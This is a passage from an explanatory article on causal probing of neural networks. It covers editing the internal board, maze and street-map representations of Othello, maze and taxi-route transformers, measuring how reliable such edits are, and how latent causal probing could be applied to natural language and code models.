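Editing a single layer would probably not have been enough, because later layers also draw on the hidden states of earlier moves, which still encode the old board.

An edit should change specific predicted moves. Suppose three neighbouring squares in a line are black, white and empty, and black is to move. Black may play on the empty square because this encloses the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, there is nothing to enclose, so the move should disappear from the predictions unless it is legal along another line.

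For a new board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 cases. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have seen such boards in training, so it can't have learned their legal moves as special cases.

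#### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but labelled discs as "mine" (the player about to move's) or "yours" (the opponent's). With these labels, linear probes could decode the board almost perfectly.

Linear probes had done badly on colour because a disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and which player that is. A linear probe for colour trained only on black's turns would succeed, because on those turns "black" and "mine" are the same label.

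Othello's rules are the same for both players, so a model that encodes discs relative to the current player can use one computation of legal moves for both. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads (the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens) attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

With the right labels, the edit became a single addition at each layer, x′ = x + αp, where p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". It worked at least as well as the gradient method:

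| Average errors | No edit | Gradient edit through an MLP probe | Adding a linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The success of fixed directions also suggests that the model had already worked out the board. In the example of the robot on a line, a fixed edit to a transcript worked because the position is a sum of the actions. The owner of an Othello disc is not a sum of the moves, since it depends on which later moves enclosed the disc. If the hidden states contained only a list of moves, no single direction could change the owner of a given square in every game.

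Even when editing a representation changes the output, the output may also depend on other information. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves increasingly often appeared in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board did. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to find them. Even so, editing the model's representation of the board after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

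Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the task with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and learned similar features of it. The representation is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one architecture, but the similarity is not evidence that the models use it.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

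In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), the text describes the whole maze, whereas the board in Othello is latent. The result therefore concerns whether the model uses its representation of the maze, not whether it discovers a hidden cause. Each prompt lists the open connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, and then gives a start and a target. The model has to write the path.

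The study examined two small transformers, Stan and Terry, that encode the order of tokens differently. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%. In both, attention heads in the first layer copied information about each pair of connected cells into the hidden state at the semicolon that followed the pair.

Spies and colleagues looked for the connections there by training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. The training needs no labels, though they used labels afterwards to match features to connections. Terry had one feature per connection, while Stan had two, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general.

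They then switched connection features on or off at every semicolon and checked whether the model's path was correct for the altered maze. Adding a connection worked more often than removing one. In Stan, adding worked in 35% of cases and removing never did. The failed removals don't show that Stan doesn't use its features, because testing a removal required a prompt with one more connection than Stan was trained on, and Stan failed on such prompts even without any edits.

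An earlier study of maze transformers tried edits with linear probes and found no effect. Spies and colleagues suggest that, in models like Stan, editing along a probe's direction disturbs the general semicolon feature as well as the connection.

A direction can be good for reading a variable but bad for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, z + n and n, where z is the variable of interest and n is another variable. The best linear probe for z has weights of 1 and −1, because subtracting the second entry removes n. Adding these weights to the hidden state raises the first entry and lowers the second, which changes n as well as z. To change z alone, you have to change only the first entry. If n is unrelated to z, you can find this direction by taking the average hidden state where z is high and subtracting the average where z is low, which is called a difference of means.

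### An accurate map and an unreliable driver

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "N NW NE". At first, these models clearly seemed to lack a coherent map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) describe the experiments and re-examine the models in *World Modeling in Transformers*.

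The most accurate model was trained on random walks, and 99% of its turns were legal. But the map that Vafa and colleagues drew from its rides looked nothing like Manhattan. The model's performance also dropped sharply when they forced the taxi away from its destination three quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the map inside the same model. They represented each intersection by a direction, the average hidden state there minus the overall average. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these directions to identify the taxi's current location at least 90% of the time.

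Their main intervention, which they call teleportation, starts with the taxi at an intersection X, one move from its goal. They pick another intersection T that is also one move from the goal but requires a different move. At one layer, they subtract 1.5 times the direction for X and add 1.5 times the direction for T. If the model uses the encoded position, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the goal, although the taxi is still at X. It did so in 93% of 200 trials. Without the edit it never did, and with the directions of random intersections it did so 8% of the time. As the two-entry example illustrates, a direction that works for reading a position may not work for changing it. Linear probes could read the position almost perfectly, but edits along their directions succeeded in at most 59% of trials.

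The evidence on streets is good but less complete than the evidence on intersections. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction into a hidden state, gave the model a legal move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. For 76.6% of streets, it was the direction of the correct next intersection. Separate linear probes, tested at intersections outside their training data, identified the next intersection in 89.2% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues call the internal map "highly faithful", a description that fits the intersections better than the streets.

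The model also encodes the direction from the taxi to its goal, as an angle around a circle. Removing this "goal compass" left more than 99% of moves legal. But among the longest trips, with the goal 18 to 32 moves away, the share that reached it fell from 94% to 23%. Removing random dimensions instead had no effect. So the model needs more than the map to reach its goal.

#### Why the rides still go wrong

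Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to errors about where the taxi is. The model encodes each of more than 4,500 intersections as a direction, but nearly all the variation among these directions lies in 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak and those dimensions are noisy, another intersection can become the most active. The model then favours moves that are legal there but may be illegal where the taxi is.

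Many of these errors do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, and the model is most likely to confuse intersections whose directions are similar. The model can also recover from an error, since it estimates the taxi's position partly from its encodings of recent positions. That dependence becomes a weakness on long rides. After about 30 moves, removing the past positions from the hidden states reduced the accuracy of decoding the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%.

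The original tests put the model in situations where the position signal is weak. Origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had 20 to go were 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test. More than half of the rides that left the street network left it from one of these states.

Even then, the model was rarely wrong on any one move. It made an illegal move on 8.5% of test rides, which matches an error rate of about 0.15% per move on rides of 60 moves. But a map reconstructed from rides includes every mistake. At that rate, 6,400 rides would add more than 500 nonexistent streets, and the map could look chaotic even though the model nearly always had the right intersection.

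Another of Vafa's measures compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same goal. If a model represents both routes as the same state, it should accept the same continuations after each, but the model often accepted different ones. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 such pairs and found that the model encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. Failures became more common when they moved the goal further away without changing the routes, which suggests that the failures came from the difficulty of the rest of the ride.

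As a final check, they added the correct intersection's direction after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Later layers can therefore use a stronger position signal. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed even when the model was given the correct intersection at every step, so position errors don't explain all the failures.

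Vafa's finding about the model's rides and Beckmann's finding about its hidden states are compatible, because the hidden states can contain a good map while the model sometimes loses its place on it. What doesn't follow from the rides is that the random-walk model lacked a map. For models trained on other data, Vafa's conclusion holds up well:

| Training rides | Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | Intersections where teleportation usually works | Test rides with no illegal move | Success with detours |
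|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 71.7% | 0.0% |

The shortest-path model was smaller and trained for less time, but the model trained on noisy shortest paths had the same size and training time as the random-walk model. The training data therefore explains most of the difference in results, probably because random walks include turns that efficient routes avoid, so predicting a random walk depends more on the exact intersection.

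### How an edit can mislead

The conclusions from all these experiments depend on the edit changing the intended variable and little else. Canby, Davies and colleagues, whose paper on causal probing came up earlier, measure both. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. Canby and colleagues combine them into a reliability score, the harmonic mean:

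reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 scores 0.64. Doing nothing has completeness 0 and selectivity 1, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

Another version of the work, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, compares several leading methods, none of which was consistently both complete and selective. Edits that try to erase a property were far less complete than edits that replace one value with another. So if a model's output doesn't change after an attempt to erase a property, the model may still encode that property.

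An edit that leaves some of the probed information in place can hide the model's dependence on it, while an edit that also changes other information can make the model appear to depend on the probed information when it doesn't. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that more powerful edits may also do more unintended damage, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour. This matters most when the expected change is simple. General damage to the hidden state could sometimes make a model write "are" instead of "is", as the edit was meant to do, but it is very unlikely to make a model produce the exact set of legal moves on a new Othello board.

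Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, try to avoid the mismatch between probe and model by not using a probe. To change a subject from singular to plural, they adjust the hidden state in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". This method was more reliable than earlier ones by Canby's measures on two grammar benchmarks. However, its success is nearly circular as evidence that a model uses grammatical number. At the last layer, the edit just adds the output vector for "are" and subtracts the one for "is", which would favour "are" in any model, even one that doesn't represent number.

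#### Readable before it affects the output

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested how the two properties develop during training in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints, using eight checkpoints for each size. Linear probes could read the target variables almost perfectly in all six from the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the output's score for distinguishing right from wrong answers rose from 0.52, about chance, to 0.91 by the end of training.

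Xun also added each probe's direction to the hidden state at one place and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of zero. Of the other five effects, four were harmful and one was helpful, with a score of 2.49 standard deviations. If none of the edits had a real effect, chance alone would produce, on average, about one helpful result beyond two standard deviations.

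This is good evidence that a probe's direction is not a dependable way to control a model, but weaker evidence that the models didn't use the variables. In Othello-GPT, edits had to cover several layers to work, and the taxi model responded much better to differences of means than to probe directions. Xun chose a simple edit so that results would be comparable across models, and does not claim that other edits would fail.

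The near-perfect probe scores at step 1,000 are also hard to interpret, because there is no untrained checkpoint to compare them with. In the taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training, edits to the position started to work at about the same stage as probes could decode it, so the lag between decoding and effective editing may not be general.

Training a model to predict the state directly can increase both probe accuracy and the effect of editing the representation. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to solve Rubik's Cubes from text that shows the scrambled cube and the moves but no intermediate states. Some models also learned to predict those states. Probes read the cube more accurately from these models, and changing the encoded cube to a different one more often produced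 a good move for the new cube. Gupta and colleagues infer that these models rely more on their cube representation. But the extra training may have put the colours into a linear form, which would make edits based on linear probes more effective even if the models relied on that representation no more than before.

### Criteria for a world model

People often describe results like these as evidence that a network has a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose a definition that researchers can test. Write the network as f₂(f₁(x)), where x is the input and f₁(x) is a hidden state. The hidden state contains a world model if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, turns it into a simplified description of the world behind the input. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

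| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function recovers the description from the input |
| Emergent | No equally simple function recovers it from the output |
| Causal | The description determines some aspect of the output |

Othello-GPT's board meets these conditions, at least approximately. The owner of a disc isn't a linear function of the moves, you can't recover the whole board from a list of legal next moves, and the edits show that the model's predictions depend on the board. The robot's position on a line fails the first condition when the input is a list of steps, because a linear probe could compute the position by adding up the steps. In the taxi model, the set of legal moves at an intersection isn't emergent, since you can read it off the model's predictions, but the intersection itself is emergent, because many intersections share the same legal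 moves.

"Learned" has a narrower meaning here than in latent causal probing. The definition compares the hidden state with the input and doesn't mention training, so a wide untrained network could satisfy its literal wording. The network's random features can make a variable linearly readable even when it can't be read linearly from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the network with a random function when the hidden state and the input differ greatly in size. Jin and Rinard's necessary indirect effect uses a stricter comparison, with a network trained on different dynamics, and also allows complex probes, but it has no counterpart to the causal condition.

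Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model deliberately leaves out behaviour, because a lookup table could predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe without containing anything you would want to call a model of the game. The random-walk taxi model plausibly has a world model by this definition but not by Vafa's, which is based on the model's rides, so part of that disagreement is about what "world model" means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also don't require a network to represent what actions do, which Beckmann's street test and the Karel experiments both examine.

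There is evidence that training contributed to the probe's results on the Karel model, but no published experiment seems to have edited the model's hidden states. Suppose the robot is in its final cell, faces up and should face right, so the model's next action is "turnRight". If researchers edited the hidden states to encode a robot facing down, a model that uses the direction should choose "turnLeft". The test would need ordinary prompts with the true final grids, because the copied grids in Jin's probing data don't show where the robot should end up.

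## Applying the method to natural language

Latent causal probing works for Karel because Jin and Rinard control everything about the training text. To use it elsewhere, a researcher needs four things that the grid world supplies:

| Requirement | Karel | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| A causal model of the text | The program generator | Nobody knows the full process |
| Exact labels for the latent variable | A simulator computes them | People annotate them and sometimes disagree |
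| Alternative dynamics | Permute the meanings of the actions | Often hard to define |
| A model trained only on this text | Yes, from random parameters | Models train on web pages, books and code together |

The labels are a bigger problem than occasional disagreement between annotators, because natural language can leave a latent value undetermined. Jin and Rinard assume that the text and its structural causal model (SCM) together determine every latent value. "I saw the man with the telescope" doesn't determine who had the telescope, so even a perfect reader could only assign a probability to each possibility.

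### Variables without an alternative text

Jin and Rinard doubt that researchers can always specify a second SCM for what they call a non-causal latent variable, such as part of speech, and this limits their method. If "turnRight" turned the robot left, the final grids in the training text would change in a predictable way. It is hard to say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb, which is the example Jin and Rinard use.

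It is tempting to change only the labels, so that "dog" counts as an adverb but the text stays the same. The definitions show why this fails. If M and M′ generate the same text, training on one is the same as training on the other. For any probe dynamics B, therefore,

acc(M, B) = acc(M′, B)

and both necessary indirect effects (NIEs) are zero:

NIE(M, M′) = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) = 0

NIE(M′, M) = acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′) = 0

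The definitions imply that neither effect can be positive, which is a stronger result than Jin and Rinard's conclusion that the two can't both be. If the probe still does worse on the new labels, M′ is not a valid baseline, because with identical text both conditions reduce to acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M, M). The drop in accuracy then shows only that the new labels are harder to predict.

Hewitt and Liang's control task is a baseline of this kind, since giving each word a random tag doesn't change any text. Selectivity therefore can't show how much the language model's training contributed. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trains linear probes to predict properties of programs from coding agents' hidden states. Its check, which retrains the probes on randomly permuted labels, has the same limitation.

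You could make the text change by exchanging "dog" and "quickly" throughout the corpus. An untrained model should learn the result as easily as ordinary English. But the probing sentences must not depend on which version is true, and "The dog barked" comes from ordinary English. A fair test set would need as many sentences like "The quickly barked", and results on those might reveal little about how the model processes normal text.

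### Editing real sentences

Some grammatical properties can change while the rest of a sentence stays the same. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, used this to edit the gender and number of nouns in real Spanish sentences. One of their examples is "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code). To make the programmer female, their algorithm takes three steps:

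1. It uses the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically, to find a noun and its dependents.
2. It changes the noun, here from "programador" to "programadora".
3. It changes the words that have to agree with the noun, so "El" becomes "La" and "talentoso" becomes "talentosa". The second "el" stays the same because it belongs to "código".

A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences and found 73 of them correct.

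A writer's intended meaning influences both the gender of a noun and the rest of the sentence, so comparing masculine sentences with feminine ones also compares their subject matter. The edits are useful because a sentence and its edited version differ only in gender, even when the result is odd, as when a man gives birth to six babies.

Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict the noun's gender from a vector that represents the whole sentence. The probes were over 90% accurate on ordinary sentences, but only around 60% accurate when the test data included the edited versions. They had apparently relied on context that tends to occur with one gender. Accuracy fell much less when the probes used the noun's own hidden state. Training new probes on both original and edited sentences improved the whole-sentence results considerably, but still left a large gap.

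Some of the fall to 60% may be due to a change in the balance of masculine and feminine nouns. In the training and development parts of the two corpora, 1,432 nouns are masculine and 338 are feminine. A probe that always answered "masculine" would score 81% on data like that, but only 50% once every sentence had its counterpart. An accuracy of 90% was therefore less impressive than it sounds, and the fall overstates how much the probes relied on context.

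This procedure has a problem similar to the one with "dog". Amini and colleagues didn't edit the gender of inanimate nouns, because each has only one. "Puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so changing its gender would mean using a different word. This violates positivity, the requirement in causal inference that every value of the cause be possible in every case you compare.

Editing sentences also differs from latent causal probing because it changes the language model's input, while the NIE concerns a change in the model's training text. The edits help to show that a probe detects gender rather than something that coincides with it, but they don't show that the model learned gender. The ending of "programadora" is visible in the text, so a probe might detect it even in the hidden states of an untrained network.

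### Changing the training text

Researchers can change the training text if they generate it from a formal grammar or an automaton. A probabilistic finite automaton is a set of states connected by arrows. It picks an arrow at random, emits that arrow's symbol, moves to the next state and repeats until it stops. The automaton is a complete causal model of the text it generates, and its states are latent variables.

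In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) used such automata to study how many examples a network needs to learn part of a language. In their causal graph, the automaton affects the dataset, which affects the trained model, which affects the model's performance. The automaton also affects performance directly, because the researchers score the model's predictions against the automaton's true probabilities.

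The fourth arrow makes the automaton a common cause of the dataset and the performance. Suppose you want to know how well models do when a symbol occurs 100 times in their training text. You could generate many corpora and keep those with 100 occurrences, which is conditioning. Or you could make every automaton generate a corpus with exactly 100 occurrences, which is intervening. If a stands for the automaton and c for the count, the average errors are

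conditioning: E[error | c] = Σₐ E[error | a, c] P(a | c)

intervening: E[error | do(c)] = Σₐ E[error | a, c] P(a)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in how they weight the automata. In an invented example, two automata are equally common, and models make an error of 1 on the simple one and 5 on the complicated one. If 90% of the corpora with 100 occurrences come from the simple automaton, conditioning gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, while intervening gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. Conditioning makes 100 occurrences look more useful than they are, because its result mostly reflects the simple automaton.

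To intervene, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues needed corpora with exact counts. For each state, they computed the probability that the rest of the string would contain a given number of occurrences, and they used these probabilities to choose each arrow so that the total always came out right. Generating corpora until one happened to have the right count would usually take far too long.

In an experiment with random automata of 50 states and ten symbols, the error on a symbol fell with intervention as the symbol became more frequent in training. Without intervention, the error rose until around 250 occurrences and then fell. It rose at first because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences of the symbol were easier to learn, much as in the invented example.

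The study measured predictions and didn't probe hidden states, but its setup would suit latent causal probing well. In its automata, the symbols so far determine the current state, so the labels would be exact. Many of the training corpora had only 500 strings, so it would be practical to train a second network on altered dynamics and measure acc(M′, M) directly instead of relying on symmetry. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues say that researchers would have to use approximate labels for natural language.

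Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, changed the latent structure of the training text and then looked inside the trained models. In their hierarchical text, one latent variable applies to a whole sequence and others apply to single segments, and some tokens depend on both kinds. Their flat text has no sequence-wide variable but the same surface statistics. (The match can't be complete, or training on the two texts would give the same models.)

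Transformers trained on the hierarchical text showed three known phenomena more strongly: induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Function vectors are compact representations of a task demonstrated in the prompt. In the Hydra effect, later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part is disabled.

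Rohweder and colleagues compared three larger models. All three phenomena appeared in a model trained on text from a formal grammar and in OLMo-1B, an open model trained on natural language, but not in a model trained on text generated from statistics of short token sequences. This is a good sign that results from synthetic grammars can carry over to real text. It is weaker evidence about what causes the phenomena in OLMo-1B, because English differs from the short-sequence text in many ways besides hierarchy. A direct test would require English with its hierarchy removed, which is hard to define.

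### Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can try to estimate the effect of the training text from an existing model. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, did this for prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in [MASK]", where the model fills in the missing word. They wanted to know whether models answer from simple statistics of their training text, such as which place occurs most often with Obama. That place is Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu.

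They drew a causal graph that connects facts, word counts, the training text and the model's predictions, and used it to find the variables they had to adjust for. If X is the cause, Y the prediction and Z the variables that could distort the comparison, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

This formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages the results over all values of Z. Elazar and colleagues also matched each case with a similar one. For instance, they used the same prompt to compare the term that appears most often alongside a subject in the training text with the term that appears second most often.

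They estimated these effects, in percentage points, for two sizes of BERT:

| Possible cause of the prediction | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| The exact statement occurs in the training text | 2.95 | 4.14 |
| The answer is the one most often found with this phrasing | 12.42 | 9.27 |
| The answer is the one most often found with this subject | 18.54 | 19.81 |

Elazar and colleagues take the last row to mean that 18.54% of BERT-base's predictions depend on the subject's most frequent companion. More precisely, if the causal graph is right, being the most frequent companion raises the chance that BERT-base predicts an answer by 18.54 percentage points on average. They found significant effects in all 32 models they tested, including 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training data. The effects are therefore not limited to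 one training run. Nobody has yet shown this for the Karel results.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the graph includes every variable that affects both the cause and the prediction. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. For example, an Italian name could make a person more likely to be mentioned with Rome in the training text, and could also lead the model to guess Rome. For the effect in the last row, they adjusted only for how often the subject and the answer occur together, which may not remove the influence of the name. The method also requires the training text. RoBERTa's training data isn't public, so they trained their own version of the model.

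Positivity also limits this approach. Word counts vary across facts, so there are cases to compare. But + means addition in nearly all code that applies it to numbers, so no adjustment could show what a model would have learned if + had meant subtraction.

### A design for code models

Code is probably the best place to try latent causal probing on a model trained on real text, because a computer can work out the latent states. Suppose you take an open code model and probe it for the values of variables in short Python programs. For the baseline, you exchange the meanings of + and −:

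| Line | True result | Result with + and − exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | x is 7 | x is 7 |
| y = 3 | y is 3 | y is 3 |
| x = x + y | x is 10 | x is 4 |
| y = x - 4 | y is 6 | y is 8 |
| x = x - y | x is 4 | x is 12 |

You generate many such programs with random operators, run them through the model, store the hidden state after each line, and compute the mediated accuracy the same way as for Karel.

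#### Assumptions that hold

The labels are exact for simple programs. *CoRE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about code, already traces Python programs as they run to record the value of every variable. The labels would be less certain for many real programs. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that if a program depends on random numbers, hidden settings or calls to outside services, a reader of the code can only assign probabilities to its states.

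The baseline is also valid, even for a pretrained model. The symmetry argument for Karel still works if the alternative world exchanges + and − in everything the model read, including arithmetic textbooks, and if the tokenizer and any later training follow the same exchange. As with the swaps in Karel, the mediated accuracy then equals the NIE on average over many training runs.

The random operators are essential because programmers use + when they want to add, and they give their variables names like "total". In human-written code, such a name could help the probe for the true results, much as the final grids may have done in the first Karel experiments.

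#### Assumptions that fail

A code model has probably read many worked sums, printed results and explanations of what + does, so the intermediate values are not truly latent. Nobody could tell which values its training text reveals, so nobody could separate bound outcomes from free ones.

A positive result would therefore mean that training on text in which + means addition made the true values easier to recover from the hidden states. Raw accuracy can't show this. A positive result still wouldn't show that the model had discovered the states behind programs from their inputs and outputs alone, because the model might have learned addition from explicit examples.

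A negative result would be hard to interpret. The sum and the difference of two whole numbers are always both odd or both even, so the two sets of labels are related, as they were when Jin swapped left and right. Exchanging + and * would make them less alike. The models may also encode little for the probes to detect, at least if they are small and trained on general text. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models prompts that paired several items with tasks, and probed for the task paired with one of the items. A code model has to make a similar link between a variable and its value. In the three models with at least a billion parameters, probe accuracy ended at 65–71%. In the two smaller models, it was about 17%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the tasks in the prompt.

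You could make the intermediate values latent again by training a small model from scratch on human-written functions with their inputs and outputs, but without comments, printed values or revealing names. You would still probe it on random programs. Because the model is small, you could also train a second one on the same corpus with + and − exchanged to test the symmetry argument directly. A positive result would be evidence that the model had inferred the hidden states, though only for a small model trained on nothing but code.
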